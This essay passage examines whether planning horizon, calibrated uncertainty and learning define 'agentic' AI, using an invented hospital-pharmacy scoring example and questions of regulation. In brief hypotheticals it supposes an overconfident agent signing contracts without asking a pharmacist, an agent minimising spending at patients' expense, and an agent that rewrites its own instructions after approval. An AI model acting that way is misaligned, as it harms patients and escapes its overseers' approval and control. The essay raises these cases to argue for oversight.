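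Counterexamples suggest that requiring learning and calibration is too strict. Leading models complete about half of the software tasks that take people 27 hours. An agent that did such work and then forgot all of it would still have planned, acted and recovered from errors. An agent that states 98% confidence and is right 90% of the time also still acts, and we still regard overconfident people as agents. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines a language-model agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent satisfies that definition even if it is overconfident and doesn't learn from its work.

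The case against requiring a long horizon is less clear. Imagine a video recommender that learns from every click and always shows the video the user is most likely to click next. Its predictions may be well calibrated, but it looks only one step ahead. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would choose differently if its recommendations began to have different effects. Foster would probably exclude it, because it never works out a course of action. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats recommenders as a boundary case. She thinks some qualify because they keep a lasting record of each user, clearly pursue a goal and affect what users do, but that many fall short.

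### A measure of agency

Bent says that to count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a measurable and lasting way, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep track of its environment's state between interactions. She then grades qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions, including learning. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies even though it can't improve with experience. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) likewise lists learning agents as one of five classes of agent, the simplest being the reflex agent.

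Bent applies the threshold inconsistently. She excludes older expert systems partly because they don't learn, but the vacuum cleaner can't learn either. Her requirement to keep track of state is also ambiguous for a frozen agent. If an "interaction" is a single tool call, the agent meets the requirement because its prompt contains the earlier results. If it is a whole task, an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't meet it.

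A scale lets people describe how a system has improved without first agreeing on where agency begins. Planning fits a scale well, because a system that can plan for next spring can pursue goals that one planning only for tomorrow cannot. Learning fits less well, because the recommender learns far more than the ordering agent but can do much less. Their ranking therefore depends on how much weight learning gets.

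Calibration hardly fits a scale that rewards acting without supervision, because better calibration can make a system less independent. The two agents described earlier each got 900 of 1,000 orders right when acting alone. One stated 98% confidence every time and never asked for help, while the other recognised 200 doubtful orders and passed them to a pharmacist. The overconfident agent ranks higher on this scale. It would be odd to say that the hospital had made its agent more agentic by teaching it to ask for help more often.

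### An agent that people can trust

Those 200 referrals do make the agent more trustworthy. *Toward Collaborative AI* (Rathnayake, 2026), a September review, finds the same weakness in six fields, including healthcare, finance and software engineering. Agents can usually do the work itself, but they often have trouble judging whether to go ahead, wait, try another approach or ask a person. Rathnayake lists "uncertainty-aware action" among four capabilities that systems still need to work well with people. The review already calls these systems agentic, so it treats good judgement about uncertainty as a further capability, not as part of what makes them agents.

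In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a broader standard called justified delegation. People should delegate a task only if they have evidence that the system is competent at it, stays within its authority, reveals what it has changed and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. Under this standard, a narrow agent with strong evidence behind it may deserve wide use within its field, and a more capable agent may deserve less authority if its actions are hard to verify.

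This reading fits the counterexamples better. The overconfident agent is an agent, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to decide when to ask for help. The frozen agent may be trustworthy while conditions stay close to those in which the hospital tested it. The recommender may be good enough for suggesting the next word in a message, where each choice has little effect later. It is riskier on a video site, where today's recommendations can change what people want to watch next year.

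However, a system doesn't always need to meet the three criteria to be trusted. The reorder script meets none of them, yet hospitals reasonably rely on such scripts because staff can work out in advance what a script will do at every stock level. The criteria matter more for a system whose actions nobody can list beforehand.

Meeting all three criteria does not make a system safe. An agent could plan a year ahead, estimate its chances accurately and learn from every order, but use these abilities to minimise spending even when this harms patients. It would be more dangerous than a less able agent with the same goal. The criteria concern how well a system pursues its objective, so people still have to check the objective and limit what the system may do.

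Handing a decision to a person doesn't guarantee a better one. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, cite evidence from combined studies that people and AI systems working together often do no better than the stronger of the two would alone. Zhu and Cai warn that people can get used to approval requests and agree without checking carefully, especially when the agent sounds confident. A pharmacist who receives 100 requests a day may catch fewer mistakes than one who receives five.

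### Scoring the four pharmacy systems

A hospital could test its systems on each criterion separately. It could test planning by offering them a discounted year's supply of a drug that expires in eight months. It could test calibration by comparing their stated confidence with results over several hundred decisions, and learning by observing what they do after a supplier that promises delivery in six days repeatedly takes nine. The table gives 0 for no sign of the ability, 1 for a partial ability and 2 for a clear one. The observations are invented, but each would justify the score next to it.

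| System | Extended horizon | Calibrated uncertainty | Learning from deployed outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder script | 0: orders the same amount whatever the expiry date | 0: places every order without estimating its chance of success | 0: keeps the same stock levels after ten late deliveries | 0 |
| Stock chatbot | 1: warns, if asked, that some packs would expire, but makes no plan | 2: forecasts at each stated confidence come true about that often, and it suggests a stock count when records are poor | 0: makes the same forecasting error next month | 3 |
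| Ordering agent | 2: buys only what the wards will use in eight months | 0: states 98% confidence for every order, but only 90% succeed | 1: allows nine days for the rest of the task, then goes back to six | 3 |
| Learning agent | 2: buys only what the wards will use in eight months | 1: was well calibrated until it last changed its methods, but not since | 2: allows nine days next month, while a copy without the stored lesson allows six | 5 |

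Holding enough stock to cover weekends doesn't show that the script plans ahead, because the project lead did that planning, just as the clock's maker did for the clock.

A total score doesn't show which ability a system lacks. The chatbot and the ordering agent both score 3, but the chatbot can't place an order, while the ordering agent is overconfident when spending money. Suppose two versions of the learning agent both score 4. One plans and learns well but is badly calibrated, so it may act confidently on a wrong lesson. The other plans well and asks when it should but never learns, so it keeps asking about the same problem. For morphine, a hospital would probably prefer the second version, since its failures mostly take up staff time.

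Using the lowest score instead of the total doesn't solve the problem, because the script, the chatbot and the ordering agent would then all score 0. Zhu and Cai reject a single autonomy level for similar reasons. Neither of the two laboratory systems they describe is simply more autonomous than the other. One plans new experiments but needs people to move materials, and the other runs an instrument around the clock but only follows a fixed protocol.

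The scores apply to a particular combination of model, harness and setting. If developers give the ordering agent a lasting memory, its learning score may rise to 2 even though the model hasn't changed. If the hospital starts buying from new suppliers, the agent's calibration may get worse even though the software is the same.

### How the criteria affect one another

Adding up scores also ignores how one ability can change the value of another. For example, overconfidence does more harm when decisions have longer consequences. Suppose a bad choice of supplier costs £40 a week, and asking a pharmacist costs £50. For a one-week order, the agent can lose at most £40, so it should never ask, and overconfidence does no harm. A 50-week contract could lose £2,000, which raises the confidence needed to act alone to 97.5%, as in the earlier example. An agent that is 98% confident but right only 90%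 of the time would then sign when it should have asked.

Plans with many steps also magnify the error. If ten independent steps must all go right, an agent that is 98% confident in each should be about 82% confident in the whole plan. If each step is actually 90% reliable, the plan succeeds only about 35% of the time, so an overestimate of 8 percentage points per step becomes one of about 47 points for the plan.

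Learning can make a well-calibrated agent miscalibrated. Suppose the agent accurately reports 90% confidence for routine orders and 60% for drugs that expire quickly. After several late deliveries, it starts ordering everything three days earlier. Routine orders now succeed 97% of the time, but more of the short-lived drugs expire on the shelf, so those orders succeed only 45% of the time. If the agent still reports 90% and 60%, it is underconfident about routine orders and overconfident about short-lived drugs.

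Checking the new figures would take the pharmacy five weeks at 20 orders a week, because it needs 100 orders to estimate a success rate of around 90% to within about 6 percentage points. An agent that revises its methods every week would always be running a version whose calibration nobody had checked. Memory can also preserve a mistake. Zhu and Cai note that a system that consistently remembers a false inference is persistent but unsafe, and they recommend testing separately whether a memory system can correct and delete what it has stored.

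Good uncertainty estimates help an agent learn by showing it where to explore. Suppose supplier A has delivered 90 of 100 orders on time and supplier B four of five. B has made so few deliveries that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 96%, so it may be better than A. An agent that recognises this might send B a few orders that could safely arrive late. If it treated B's 80% record as a firm figure, it would never use B again and never find out whether B is better. If B had delivered 800 of 1,000 orders on time, the agent would learn little from a trial.

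A longer horizon also slows learning. Weekly orders give the agent about 50 results a year, while a year-long contract gives it one. An agent that relies on long contracts therefore has the least evidence for checking its calibration in the decisions where it most needs to be well calibrated.

### The costs of strict and loose definitions

If a law applied only to systems that met all three criteria, some of the riskiest systems would escape it. An ordering agent that can spend $50,000 without approval but overstates its confidence and repeats its mistakes wouldn't count as agentic. A developer could even avoid the law by making a system worse, for example by deleting its memory every night.

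Osmond and Jego describe a milder version of this problem. They warn that reserving "agentic AI" for systems at autonomy level 4 or 5 would create a safe harbour for level 3 systems, which use a single model to plan and carry out several steps, without lasting memory. These systems already have the tools and the loop that make an agent risky. They might still fall under general AI law, such as the EU's AI Act. But Osmond and Jego argue that the Act relies on a fixed "intended purpose", which works poorly when a system chooses its steps as it goes and its developer can't predict them.

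A loose definition, by contrast, includes too much. If anything that observes and acts is agentic, a company can sell the reorder script as agentic AI without changing its code. Buyers then learn little from the label, and a regulator may apply tests designed for unpredictable systems to a fixed rule. Bent quotes a news site's definition of AI agents as software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI. That definition could include the stock chatbot, even though it can't order anything.

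Loose usage also makes research harder to compare. Bent describes two papers about "agents" from the same conference. One is about connecting several language models to make medical decisions, and the other is about training programs to play games such as hide-and-seek. Researchers may learn nothing about one kind of system from a test designed for the other, so anyone who claims that "agents" have improved needs to specify which kind.

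Willison's definition avoids both problems for language models, because it excludes the script and includes the frozen agent. But it excludes systems built without a language model, however much they can do. A law could avoid relying on the word "agentic" by applying to any system that can make large or irreversible changes without approval. It could then use the three criteria to help decide how much authority each system should have. Such a law would cover the overconfident ordering agent because of its spending power, and the agent's poor calibration would be a reason to reduce that power.

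### Why an operator may withhold learning

A hospital may also have good reasons not to let its agent learn while in use. Suppose it tests an agent on several hundred orders and approves it. If the agent then rewrites its own instructions, the hospital is running a system it never approved. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) calls this "regime uncertainty", meaning that what governs the system's behaviour can drift or change suddenly, outside the users' control and sometimes without their knowledge. Zhu and Cai recommend linking test results to specific versions of the model and harness, so people can see when a change has made the system worse.

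Osmond and Jego worry that a law which defines agents as learners could require new certification whenever a system seems to have evolved, even though its weights are frozen. But stored notes can also change the system's later orders. A hospital that wants to keep running exactly what it approved must therefore freeze the system's persistent memory, instructions and tools as well as its weights, and make sure its supplier doesn't replace the model.

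Freezing everything limits the agent's autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which may be just what the hospital wants. But suppliers and wards keep changing, so the agent, like the wasp, gradually ends up following a routine that no longer fits its circumstances. One compromise is to record outcomes while the agent runs, let developers prepare a revised version, and test that version before it replaces the old one. The agent then learns a few times a year instead of every day, and a known mistake may continue for months unless staff correct it by hand. These periodic updates are at the lowest of the three levels of learning on Bent's scale, but they may well be the best choice for a hospital.
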